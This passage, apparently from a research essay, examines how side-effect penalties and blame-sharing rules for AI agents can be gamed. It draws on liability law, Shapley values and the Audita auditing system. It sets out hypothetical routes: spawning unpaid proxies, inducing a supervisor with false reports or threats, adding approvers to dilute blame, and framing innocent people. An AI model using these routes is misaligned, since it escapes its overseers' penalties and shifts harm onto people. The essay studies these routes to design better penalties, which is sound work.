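In an exchange under Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna disputed how small the penalty for creating a subagent would be. That penalty depends on the baseline. If each action is compared with doing nothing for one step, an agent that has finished building a subagent can avoid further penalties by doing nothing, so only the building itself can be penalized. Some versions of the baseline use inaction rollouts, which also compare what would happen over several later steps if the agent did nothing. Krakovna argued that the world with the subagent would differ from the world without it during those steps, so the agent would be penalized for creating it.

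Armstrong replied that the penalty for creating a subagent also has to be larger than the penalty for other useful actions. Creating a subagent with fine control over its effects might be the least penalised way to get anything done. Krakovna accepted that the penalties should be compared this way. She also acknowledged that creating a subagent can benefit the agent by exempting it from later stepwise comparisons, which can repeatedly penalise ordinary corrections such as turning the wheel to stay on a winding road. She saw this as a general fault in inaction rollouts that researchers needed to fix.

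By the end, they disagreed less about whether creating a subagent incurs no penalty than about whether it incurs a smaller one than doing the task directly. Armstrong worked out his examples by hand, so they show that the loophole exists but not how easily a trained agent would find it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's later method closes part of the loophole by starting from the damage the whole team of robots does, but it takes the list of robots as given.

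### Companies that cannot pay

Companies have long been able to put dangerous work into a separate legal entity. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when the party that causes a harm can't pay for it. A party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a precaution costs $5,000 and reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 2%. It prevents $8,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a party with only $30,000 in assets would reduce its own expected payment by just $2,400, so it would skip the precaution. In Shavell's model of strict liability, parties with assets below a threshold take no care, and above it care increases with assets.

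A negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it failed to take proper care, gives a stronger incentive to take care. If the party in the example had $60,000, it would still skip the precaution under strict liability, because the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only $4,800. Under negligence it would take the precaution, because that would eliminate its entire expected payment of $6,000. Neither rule affects a party with nothing to lose, such as a proxy whose penalties nobody feels.

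Shavell also separated two effects. A party that can't pay for the harm it causes takes too little care, and it takes up dangerous activities it should avoid. His example of the second is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An agent that does not pay for its proxies has both incentives. It can run its pumps carelessly through them and start pumps it would never have run in its own name.

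Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards whose harm appears many years after exposure, such as those that cause occupational diseases. The delay gives a company time to move the hazardous work into a separate firm before anyone can file a claim. They linked changes in liability rules to the entry of small corporations into risky industries. That evidence is indirect, since new firms might enter for ordinary market reasons when liability rises. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of pollution releases across US states, found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability but had not necessarily grown in number.

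The Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* provides a better test. Before it, US federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up a toxic site if its subsidiary was insolvent. Some made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Others made them pay only if company law allowed the court to ignore the legal separation between the two companies, a much narrower condition. The Supreme Court ruled that neither control nor the power to control was enough. A parent would have to pay only if the narrower condition was met or if it had operated the polluting plant itself.

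Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. The data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. Their main tests compared plants that had the same parent and emitted the same chemicals, so a change that affected a whole company or a whole chemical could not explain the result.

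Toxic ground emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents gained protection. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, as one would expect if the change in parents' liability caused the rise. Akey and Appel also found that the protected parents' plants made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, while output and employment barely changed. The rise in emissions was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, which were the most likely to leave a bill unpaid.

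The size of the emissions result is uncertain. Akey and Appel took the logarithm of one plus the pounds emitted, a common way to handle data with many zeros. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw showed in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (2022) that this method can produce estimates with the wrong sign. They re-analysed data from six published papers, including Akey and Appel's, with a method that avoids the problem. The main estimate changed markedly in all six and changed sign in three. This criticism applies less to the drop in pollution-reducing changes, because Akey and Appel measured whether a plant had made such a change and did not use a logarithm.

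The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, a 39% increase in toxic emissions for each added layer of corporate hierarchy. This is only an association, and companies with dirtier plants may add layers because the plants are dirty or for other reasons.

### Starting again under a new name

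An agent can also replace an identity that has a bad record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the internet, where creating a new name may take only a few keystrokes.

In their model, players meet at random and each chooses whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Everyone can see what each name did in the past. If players can't change names, they can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who defects. But if they can change names freely, a player can defect and return under a new name as an apparent newcomer.

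Players can still sustain most of the cooperation if established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to put up with it. A new name then costs something, so keeping a good one is worthwhile. But honest newcomers pay as well. Friedman and Resnick proved that with many players and occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round and the same number of new ones arrives, the average payoff per round can't be much above

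1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 under full cooperation. With α = 0.1, that is about 0.95. A designer who responds to disposable proxies by assigning extra blame to every new identity would impose the same kind of cost on honest newcomers.

### Fees, deposits and charging the creator

Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee as a more explicit way to make names costly. The fee works badly when players value money differently. In one of their examples, wealthy players feel a fee only one hundredth as much as poor players do. A player gains 1 unit by defecting once, so the fee would have to be about 100 to deter a wealthy player. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds can earn only about 10 units by cooperating, so they would never join.

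A fee for AI proxies has a similar problem. A fee just above 10 units stops an agent that pays all its bills from splitting two interchangeable pumps between proxies. But an agent that hands both pumps to one unpaid proxy saves its whole bill, which is half the harm from the spill, or 30 units here. A fee high enough to deter this when the harm is large would also discourage an agent from starting a harmless helper to sort files.

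Deposits tie the penalty more closely to the harm. The agent sets aside some of its own reward when it creates a proxy, and the designer deducts the proxy's share of any harm from that deposit. Friedman and Resnick pointed out that deposits need a central authority to decide who misbehaved, which was a drawback because internet users distrusted such authorities. In training, the designer already has that role. The remaining weakness, which Shavell described, is that a deposit of 10 units deters no more than a liability of 10, even if the proxy's share is 20.

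Very large deposits solve that problem but can exclude useful activity. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would keep out people who could easily cover the expected loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, weighs the same drawback against the benefits and adds that compulsory insurance makes people more careful only when insurers can observe how much care they take, and otherwise weakens their incentive to be careful.

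The most direct remedy is to charge the agent for what its proxies do, as the law charges employers for some of their employees' wrongs. The details matter, even with one pump and one proxy. Suppose the agent starts a proxy, the proxy runs the pump, and the supervisor leaves the valve open:

| How the designer treats the proxy | What the agent pays |
|---|---|
| Ignores the fact that the agent started it | 0 |
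| Counts starting it as one more contribution to the spill | 20 |
| Does the same, then adds the proxy's share to the agent's | 40 |
| Treats the agent and the proxy as one party | 30 |

In the second row, the spill requires the supervisor, the agent and the proxy, so each bears a third. The agent's share is still smaller than if it ran the pump itself, and it can reduce that share further with a longer chain in which each proxy starts the next. With m proxies, its share is 60/(m + 2), so four proxies reduce it to 10.

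Adding up the bills turns that discount into a surcharge, which gives the agent a reason to merge identities instead. Only in the last row does the agent face the same charge as if it had run the pump itself. That approach also requires the designer to know which identities belong to the agent, which is a separate technical problem.

The designer must also decide which proxies count. A rule that counts only the proxies an agent controls gives the agent a reason to give up control, as Armstrong described. For the same reason, the courts' old control tests could have encouraged parent companies to supervise their subsidiaries less. Counting every proxy the agent creates avoids this problem. The agent may then be held responsible for conduct it couldn't have prevented once the proxy was running, but it could have decided not to start the proxy. The case is harder when the agent persuades an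 independent person to act instead of creating a proxy.

### Where companies are a poor guide

A subsidiary usually has some assets to lose, so even a well-protected parent has a reason to limit the damage. A software proxy may have no assets, and it may cost almost nothing to create, whereas a new company needs paperwork and leaves records. Both differences suggest that agents could exploit proxies more than companies exploit subsidiaries. But managers know what limited liability is and can ask lawyers how to use it. An agent trained by trial and error would have to discover the advantage during training or work it out by reasoning, so we can't infer from the emissions data how often agents would do the same.

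A designer can also subtract any number from an agent's reward, whereas a court can't collect more than a company owns. An agent escapes the penalty for its proxies because the designer applies it in the wrong place, not because the penalty exceeds what the agent has. The usual defence of limited liability doesn't apply either. Akey and Appel list its benefits for shareholders, such as making it easier to spread investments over many companies, but an agent's proxies have no shareholders to protect.

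The comparison fails most clearly when the proxy is a copy of the agent. If both copies run on the same neural network and the designer trains that network on the penalties of both, the proxy's penalty changes the agent's behaviour too. The agent then can't escape a penalty by shifting it to the proxy, because only the total penalty across the copies matters. This protection disappears if the proxy is a different model, an ordinary script or a copy whose penalties the designer leaves out of training.

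## Who is charged when the agent gets someone else to act?

A proxy acts for the agent that started it. A human supervisor has her own job and judgment, but an agent may be able to get her to do something just by telling her to. An action she takes because of what the agent did is called an induced action.

Suppose an open valve now spills 60 units without any pump running. The supervisor would have kept it closed today, but the AI agent told her to open it, and she did. The agent's default is to send no message, and the supervisor's is to keep the valve closed. The agent's share of the blame depends on what the designer holds fixed when working out what would have happened without the message.

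### Actions, policies and responses

One option is to hold everyone else's actions fixed. If we remove the message but keep the supervisor's action, the valve is still open and 60 units still spill. The message therefore adds nothing to the harm any group causes, so the agent is charged 0 and the supervisor is charged 60. The Shapley value, the raw Banzhaf value and the difference score all give this result, because the harm game includes the fact that she opened the valve but not why.

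We could also treat each party's contribution as a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The supervisor's policy is to open the valve if the agent tells her to, and her default policy is to keep it closed whatever the agent says. The valve now stays closed if we replace either party's policy with its default. The spill therefore happens only with both policies, and each party's Shapley value is 30 units.

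The designer can also remove the message and let the supervisor respond to its absence. The supervisor then keeps the valve closed and nothing spills, so the message's effect is 60 units. This is the agent's difference score when the designer holds policies fixed instead of actions. The supervisor's difference score is also 60.

| What the designer uses | Agent pays | Supervisor pays | Agent's saving compared with opening the valve itself |
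|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, any of the three rules | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Policies, Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Policies, difference score | 60 | 60 | 0 |

An agent that optimizes its reward would prefer the first row, which gives it the strongest incentive to have the supervisor turn the handle. The second row halves that incentive, but the agent can restore some of it by adding people, just as it could with a chain of proxies. For example, passing the message through a foreman reduces the agent's share to 20. The third row is the only one in which the agent gains nothing by getting someone else to act.

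The second row also depends on the supervisor's default policy. If supervisors at the plant are supposed to follow the agent's instructions, the designer might choose obedience as the default. The message is then enough to cause the spill, and the agent is charged all 60 units. So the agent benefits if the default is to ignore its instructions, even if every supervisor actually follows them.

### How much of an effect passes through a person?

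Many actions affect the outcome both directly and through other people's reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure the part of the effect that passes through particular people or AI agents.

Suppose the agent raises the pressure in a pipe with a leaky seal. The supervisor sees the gauge and opens the valve to relieve the pressure, which she wouldn't otherwise have done. The spill depends on both:

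| | Valve closed | Valve open |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure | 0 | 10 |
| High pressure | 20 | 60 |

The total effect of raising the pressure is 60 units. To find the part that passes through the supervisor, we compare three worlds. In the first, the agent leaves the pressure alone and the supervisor keeps the valve closed. In the second, the actual world, the agent raises the pressure and the spill is 60. In the third, the agent raises the pressure but the supervisor keeps the valve closed, as in the first. The spill is then 20, so the other 40 units pass through her.

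An older method, path-specific effects, compares only two worlds by blocking some of the arrows in a causal diagram. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how the method can give wrong results when a clinician and an AI treat a patient over several rounds. If the clinician looks only at the patient's condition, one version of the method finds no effect through her, even when the AI's first treatment changes that condition and therefore her later decisions. A modified version fixes this but can find an effect through a clinician who never overrides the AI.

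In a setting with chance events, the calculation has four steps:

1. Start from a record of what happened, and draw values for the hidden chance events that are consistent with it.
2. Replay the events with the same luck but a different action, and note what the chosen people or agents do.
3. Replay them with the original action. Make the chosen parties do what they did in step 2 and everyone else do what the record shows.
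4. Repeat with new draws, average the outcomes, and subtract the actual outcome.

The record alone doesn't determine the answer, because two causal models can fit the same data and give different answers about what would have happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume that the chance events are independent and that a higher draw never moves a variable to an earlier value in some fixed ordering. When they used the wrong ordering in a test with six agents moving through a graph, the estimates could be far off.

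Triantafyllou and colleagues' main experiment simulated the treatment of sepsis. In each round the AI recommended one of eight treatments, which went ahead unless the clinician overrode it. The aim was to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them earlier. The researchers trained the AI on a slightly inaccurate model of the illness, so that the clinician had reason to override it, and varied how much the clinician trusted it. At each level of trust, they collected 100 simulated patients whose treatment failed. Across all of these cases, they found 9,197 single actions that, if changed, would have made success at least 80% likely.

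Often the change would have worked mainly because the clinician would have responded differently. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high, at 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's selected actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. The average size of this effect fell as trust rose and reached zero at complete trust.

An agent's effects can pass through a person even if she trusts it completely. The clinician with complete trust never overrides the AI, so her action is the same whatever it recommends, and no effect passes through her. The supervisor who opens the valve on request may trust the agent just as much, but she turns the handle herself, so her action changes with the message and all 60 units pass through her. If the agent could open the valve and she could only veto it, no effect would pass through a supervisor who never used her veto. An agent that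 wasn't penalized for effects passing through people would therefore have an incentive to get people to carry out its instructions, not just approve them.

### Dividing the effect

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues went on to divide an action's total effect into a part that passes through later actions and a part that passes through the environment. In the example with the leaky seal, the first part is the 40 units that pass through the supervisor. The second is the effect of raising the pressure while she keeps the valve closed, which is 20 − 0 = 20, so the total effect is 60.

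The second part has to be measured with the valve closed. With the valve open, raising the pressure adds 60 − 10 = 50 units, and the two parts would total 90. The extra 30 units occur only when the pressure is high and the valve is open, so they would be counted in both parts. The formula counts them only in the part that passes through the supervisor. If she were charged for that part and the agent for the rest, her share would be 40 and the agent's 20. The Shapley value over policies reverses those shares, giving the agent 40 and her 20.

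Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the part of an effect that passes through several parties among those parties. They illustrate the whole method with a simulated patient whose treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's recommendation in round 10. Overriding the recommendation would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. Of the effect of overriding it, 54.4% passes through the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't be expected to predict the AI's responses should bear only 73.5% of the blame for her action, the share that remains after removing the part that passes through the AI.

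If the same discount applied when an agent gets a person to act, the agent would be charged nothing for the message about the valve, because the message's whole effect passes through the supervisor. Attributing that effect to her would reward inducement as much as holding her action fixed does.

But the clinician's discount depends on what she could predict as well as on the route the effect took. An agent that expected the supervisor to obey would get no discount under that principle. The designer would then have to determine what the agent could predict, and the agent would benefit from seeming to understand people poorly. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose their method for reviewing failures after they happen, and they didn't train agents to minimize these scores.

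The method can also give a score of zero to someone who only gives instructions. In another experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues had a language model plan for two robots that delivered objects. They made one robot pick up a different object from the one the planner had asked for, and the planner changed its delivery instructions in response. The planner still scored zero, because its instructions could affect the world only through the robots' actions, which the method treats separately. For the same reason, a foreman who passed on the agent's message would get zero and the supervisor would get the full 60.

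### Removing an agent or replacing it

A party that only gives instructions can look far more important if we judge it by removing it and running everything again. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of language models on crafting items in a Minecraft-like game, office work, research and programming. Some teams had an orchestrator, which assigned subtasks and combined the results but had no tools for acting on the environment. In every such team, removing the orchestrator did more harm than any other removal. The Shapley value of removing it ranged from −0.16 to −0.34, on a scale where 1 is complete success.

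When Lu and colleagues changed the orchestrator's underlying model instead of removing the orchestrator, the values ranged only from −0.04 to +0.03. The teams needed an orchestrator, but another model could usually do the job about as well. The choice of default also matters when an agent sends a harmful message. If any model the designer might substitute would also have told the supervisor to open the valve, comparing the agent with a substitute would reduce its penalty to zero.

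Rerunning a team with every possible combination of members takes many runs, so Lu and colleagues also asked a language model to predict how the team would do with some members missing. On the crafting tasks, its predictions disagreed with the actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the team failed. More capable models weren't consistently more accurate. A designer who asks a model what the supervisor would have done without the message may get similar errors.

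Grouping the agents also changed their scores. The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value that first divides the total among groups, then divides each group's share among its members. Lu and colleagues put the workers in one group and the orchestrator in another. They measured how evenly the scores were spread on a scale from 0, where one agent has the whole score, to 1, where all agents have equal scores. For removals in the research teams that worked only through an orchestrator, this measure rose from 0.629 under the Shapley value to 0.860 under the Owen value. The rankings changed much less, with an average correlation of 0.91 between the two rules for removals. The similar rankings are reassuring for an engineer deciding which agent to fix first, but they are less helpful for setting a penalty, because an agent responds to the size of its penalty.

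These scores mostly measure success at a task, and no agent stood to gain by changing its own score. An agent's contribution to success may also be a poor guide to the harm it causes. When Lu and colleagues scored a medical team separately on diagnosis and on ethics questions, the ranking of its members almost reversed.

### Informed choices and innocent agents

The calculations so far leave out whether the supervisor understood what she was doing, which matters a great deal in law. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of responsibility for the result. Lawyers say such an act breaks the chain of causation. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), the legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote that the second person must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully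 aware of what they are doing, and free of pressure resulting from the first person's conduct.

*Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) describes an English case in which a man named Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because the victim had made a free and informed choice to inject himself.

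The legal result is different when the second person doesn't know that what they are doing is harmful. If someone fills a syringe with poison and a nurse injects it believing it is medicine, the law treats the poisoner as the killer and the nurse as an innocent agent.

Consider three messages that could have led the supervisor to open the valve. In the first, the agent falsely tells her that the pipe is empty. In the second, it threatens to report an old mistake of hers unless she opens the valve. In the third, it truthfully tells her that opening the valve will save an hour's work and spill 60 units, and she decides that the hour is worth it. She would have kept the valve closed without the message in all three cases. The table shows what the agent pays, with the legal rule in the last column putting the whole spill on one party:

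| Message | Actions fixed, Shapley value | Policies, Shapley value | Message removed | Intervening-act rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Threat | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| True report | 0 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

The Shapley value can partly capture this distinction if we change the supervisor's default policy to what a reasonable supervisor would do on receiving the same message. A reasonable supervisor would believe the false report and open the valve, so the agent would be charged 60 units. She would keep the valve closed after the true report, so each party would be charged 30.

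Real cases are harder to classify than those in the table. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses one in which a man called Field secretly drugged someone for months to make him doubt his sanity, then, hoping to kill him, encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal upheld Field's conviction, reasoning that the victim's decision wasn't informed because he didn't know Field's purpose. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this unconvincing because the purpose didn't change the drink, and gives more weight to the months of manipulation. A supervisor could likewise know how much the valve will spill but not why the agent wants it open.

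Pressure also varies in strength. Wallace threw acid over a former lover, leaving him in constant pain. He later chose euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors had confirmed that he was of sound mind. His choice was deliberate and informed, but her attack had driven him to it. The trial judge ruled that she had no murder charge to answer. The Court of Appeal sent the charge to the jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

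*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers an approach based on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's work, in which responsibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how much the second person's reaction was to be expected, and on how much of it came from the first person's conduct rather than the second person's character. Someone who needs only a slight push usually bears more of the responsibility. But if the first person knowingly exploits a weakness, the slightness of the push is no excuse. This exception could apply to an AI agent that learns which supervisors are easiest to persuade.

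Hart and Honoré's rule has some support in how people ordinarily judge causes. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychological experiments support the importance Hart and Honoré gave to choices and abnormal events. People might therefore readily accept a penalty based on the rule. The agent could still avoid the penalty by finding someone willing to do the harm knowingly and giving them accurate information.

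A person who encourages an informed adult to commit a crime may still be liable as an accomplice, even if the adult's choice broke the chain of causation. Kennedy wasn't an accomplice because the victim committed no crime by injecting himself. A designer who copied the rule about intervening acts but not accomplice liability would give the agent a reason to persuade people to act instead of acting itself.

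### The price of charging for every reaction

Charging the agent for every reaction to its messages would remove that incentive, but also penalize honest advice. Suppose an agent earns 5 units of task reward for each accurate report. One report in ten leads the supervisor to cause a spill penalized at 60 units, so the expected penalty is 6 units per report. The agent does better by staying silent, even if each report saves the plant 100 units on average, because its reward doesn't include that saving.

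If silence is the default, the agent also isn't penalized for noticing a dangerous fault and keeping quiet. An agent that is penalized for people's reactions also has a reason to stop them from reacting. It might lock the supervisor out of the valve room, much as the robot in the grid world pushed the sushi away before the human could eat it.

The designer could credit the agent with the harm its advice prevents, but would then have to estimate accidents that never happened. It is simpler to make an honest report, rather than silence, the agent's default. If the supervisor would have kept the valve closed after an honest report, the agent's difference score is 60 for the false report, 60 for the threat, and 0 for the true report, which is now the default. An agent that stays silent is also charged for any harm that an honest report would have prevented.

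This default gives the same answers as the intervening-act rule in the table, without a separate judgment about how freely the supervisor acted. But the designer has to specify what an honest report includes. An agent can mislead someone with true statements by leaving out the one that matters, and it can choose whom to tell. It may not need to send a message if it can arrange for someone's ordinary behaviour to determine the outcome.

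## Can an agent make a blameless person a real cause of the harm?

Whether someone's action causes a harm often depends on what others do. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example in which two factories can dump a pollutant into a river, and it takes 15 kg to kill the fish. Factory B dumps 10 kg. If factory A dumps 20 kg, the fish would die even if B dumped nothing. If A dumps only 10 kg, the fish would survive if B dumped nothing. B does the same thing in both cases, but it is pivotal only in the second, meaning that its action decides whether the fish die, given what A did.

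A's choice therefore changes B's share of the harm as well as its own. Between the first case and the second, B's difference score rises from zero to the whole harm, and its Shapley value rises from zero to half. An AI agent can likewise change how much a person contributed to a harm without persuading her to do anything and without her doing anything wrong.

### Adding people who must approve

Suppose an AI agent at the plant proposes to drain a tank, a person approves the plan, and 60 units spill. The agent's default is to propose nothing and the approver's is to refuse. The spill needed both of them, so the Shapley value assigns 30 units to each. If the plan instead needs approval from three people, there are four necessary parties and each bears 15. With h approvers, the agent's share is

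60/(1 + h).

The plan and the spill are the same as before, but the agent's share has halved and the people's combined share has risen from 30 units to 45.

This dilution happens only if the plan needs every approval. Suppose all three people approve, but the plant requires just m approvals. The agent completes the group that causes the spill if it joins after at least m approvers, so its share is 60 × (4 − m)/4:

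| Approvals required | Agent | Each of the three approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |

When one approval is enough, the approvers can replace each other, and adding two approvers raises the agent's share from 30 units to 45. An agent trying to reduce its share would therefore favour unanimous approval.

The agent's raw Banzhaf value falls even faster, from 30 units with one approver to 7.5 with three, because the agent adds harm to only one of the 2^h groups of approvers. But its difference score stays at 60 and its degree of responsibility stays at 1 however many necessary approvers there are, since the agent could still have prevented the spill alone. Running two interchangeable pumps, by contrast, reduced the difference score to zero.

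A designer can't treat every extra approver as a manipulation, because approvers who read the plans prevent spills. If each approver independently catches half of the bad plans, three approvers let through one bad plan in eight, compared with one in two for a single approver. The agent's expected penalty per bad plan then falls from 15 units to about 1.9, mostly because fewer spills occur. If the approvers sign every plan, going from one to three still cuts the agent's penalty from 30 to 15 but prevents no spills. An approver who refuses plans also reduces the agent's task reward, so the agent gains most from approvers who never refuse.

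*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses "diffusion of responsibility" for outcomes that have more than one responsible party, and treats it as generally undesirable. But Naumov and Tao (2025) proved in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that two parties can rule it out only if one of them decides alone, and larger groups only by electing one member to decide alone. So a designer who wants several people to be able to stop a plan must accept that several people may be responsible for it.

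### Changing who is likely to take part

The agent can also benefit from changing how likely other people are to act. *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu, 2019) studies games in which each player takes part with some probability. An attacker with a limited budget can change everyone's probability except the target's, and tries to lower the target's Shapley value. The target would be a rival if the game divided gains, but when it divides a harm, an agent would target itself to reduce its own share of the blame.

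Two of their games divide the credit for scientific papers. In the first, a group of authors gets credit for a paper if at least one of the paper's authors is in the group. In the second, all of them have to be. If everyone is certain to take part, each of a paper's n authors gets 1/n of the credit in both games. But to lower an author's credit, the attacker has to make the coauthors more likely to take part in the first game and less likely to in the second.

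When the games divide a harm, only one of these changes shifts blame without reducing the harm. Suppose a flood in the plant does 60 units of harm, the agent's pump is certain to run, and a worker opens a tap with probability p. If the flood needs both the pump and the tap, the expected harm is 60p and the agent's expected share is 30p. Reducing p from 1 to 1/2 halves the agent's share, but it also halves the expected harm, as the designer wants.

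If either the pump or the tap is enough to cause the flood, the flood does 60 units of harm whatever the worker does. The agent's expected share is 60 − 30p, where p is the probability that the worker acts. Raising p from 1/2 to 1 doesn't reduce the harm, but it lowers the agent's share from 45 units to 30 and raises the worker's from 15 to 30, even though she may only be doing her job more often.

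Istrate and colleagues also studied how hard it is to find the best attack. If every paper has two authors, the attacker only has to rank the target's coauthors by the value of their joint papers relative to the cost of changing each coauthor's probability, then spend the budget in that order. Choosing which coauthors to remove entirely is NP-hard in the game that requires all of a paper's authors. Istrate and colleagues proved these results but didn't test whether anyone behaves this way.

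### Involvement and culpability

More generally, an agent can make a person's innocent act decisive for the harm by making its own conduct depend on what that person does. An accurate record will not clear her, because the harm would not have happened without her act.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) responds to this problem by separating involvement in a harm from culpability for it. Audita is an auditing system for groups of AI agents, robots and people. Each party cryptographically signs its messages and records with each one the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect it should have. After a harm, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the harm. It then looks for sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, ignoring any set that includes a message that didn't need to be removed. A party's involvement is 1 divided by the number of messages in the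 smallest remaining set that contains one of its own.

This is essentially Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, so adding necessary approvers would not dilute the agent's grade.

Audita finds a party culpable only if the party was involved and also broke a duty. A duty must be a test that a computer can apply to the party's own recorded messages, any required messages it failed to send, and the inputs it received. Other parties' accusations do not count as evidence. Suppose the approver's duty is to refuse any plan that shows a pressure above a set limit. If the plan showed a lower pressure and she approved it, her involvement in the spill may be 1, but her culpability is 0.

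Du and Chen state this protection in general form in their Theorem 1: a party whose recorded conduct met its duties is never culpable, whatever the others do under their own valid signatures. They acknowledge that the theorem follows from how they built the system, which allows a finding of culpability only when the party's own record shows a breach. Still, the causal test alone could not provide this protection, because other parties can raise an innocent person's involvement to 1.

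Theorem 2 is about the parties who raised the innocent person's involvement. It requires a reference policy for each party, which describes how the party should behave. The system replays the events with some of the parties' departures from their reference policies undone. If the innocent person's involvement then drops, the system reports the smallest changes that make it drop and uses the same formula to grade the parties whose departures were undone. The report, which Du and Chen call a certificate, identifies what made her decisive, which may not be what caused the harm, because under the reference policies the harm might have occurred whatever she did.

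In that situation, the departure turned an unavoidable harm into one that somebody could have prevented, which may have been a good thing to do. Du and Chen therefore find a party culpable of framing someone only if its departure broke a duty. But under this condition, an agent also escapes culpability if it deliberately made a person decisive without breaking any duty. The certificate would still name the agent, but a penalty based on culpability would be zero.

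### How much the record can establish

The guarantees depend on three assumptions. All components must be able to run again exactly as before, all influence between the parties must pass through recorded messages, and nobody may steal a signing key. The first assumption is hard to meet if the system includes people, because nobody can rerun a person's decision. Even for hosted AI models whose output can vary between runs, replays provide only statistical evidence.

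Du and Chen tested the system in a simulated factory. In 600 incidents, an attacker with a valid key used its own conduct to make a compliant party decisive. In every incident, that party's involvement reached 1.0, its culpability stayed at 0, and the certificate named the attacker. In another test, the attacker arranged for a third party's harmless departure to look like the cause of the framing. In all 330 trials, the system named the real attacker and did not convict the third party.

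The perfect scores are less impressive than they would be against an independent attacker, because Du and Chen derived the attacks from their own theorems. They say the tests check whether the software delivers the predicted guarantees. They based the test accidents partly on 42 public records of robot accidents but have not tried the system on physical robots.

They also moved 31% of the coordination off the record, which made 0.157 of the responsibility invisible. The system still did not assign anyone too much responsibility in any of 1,200 trials. That is reassuring for innocent people, but an agent whose influence goes unrecorded is penalized too little. Influence through the environment, such as a change in pipe pressure, can also escape the record.

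The verdicts also depend heavily on who writes the duties. With the causal facts held fixed, changing the duty standard flipped the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. Choosing a duty is much like choosing a default, because either choice can determine who is blamed for the same events.

No choice of duties can catch every harmful mistake without also blaming some parties who did as they should. Du and Chen call a standard sound if it passes all conduct that complies with the duties, and complete if it catches every wrong output that caused a harm. They prove (Theorem 4) that no standard based only on recorded conduct can be both when honest mistakes are possible. A single harmful mistake by a party who complied with every duty is enough for the proof, because a sound standard must pass the same mistake that a complete one must catch. To avoid this conflict, a standard would have to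 determine whether the output was correct, which means solving the original task.

### What the agent pays after the person is cleared

Clearing the approver doesn't by itself restore the agent's incentive to avoid the spill. Du and Chen's grades don't add up to a fixed total, so a designer who wants to use their verdicts with the Shapley value has to decide what to do with the share of someone who is not culpable. Suppose the agent broke a duty and the approvers did not:

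| What the designer does with the approvers' shares | Agent pays, one approver | Agent pays, three approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them with the approvers | 30 | 15 |
| Cancels them | 30 | 15 |
| Moves them to the party that broke a duty | 60 | 60 |

Cancelling the shares is fair to the approvers but leaves the agent with the same discount. Moving them to the agent removes the discount, but if everyone complied, there is nobody to move the shares to. An agent penalized only when it is culpable would then have no reason to avoid harms that its duties don't cover, which the side-effect penalty was meant to prevent. For such cases, the designer could use the difference score and penalize the agent 60 units, whether or not it was at fault.

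Moving the shares also gives the agent an incentive to put the approver in breach of her duties. With one approver, the agent bears 60 units if she met her duties and 30 if she, too, broke one, so putting her in breach reduces its share by 30 units.

### A duty that nobody could fulfil

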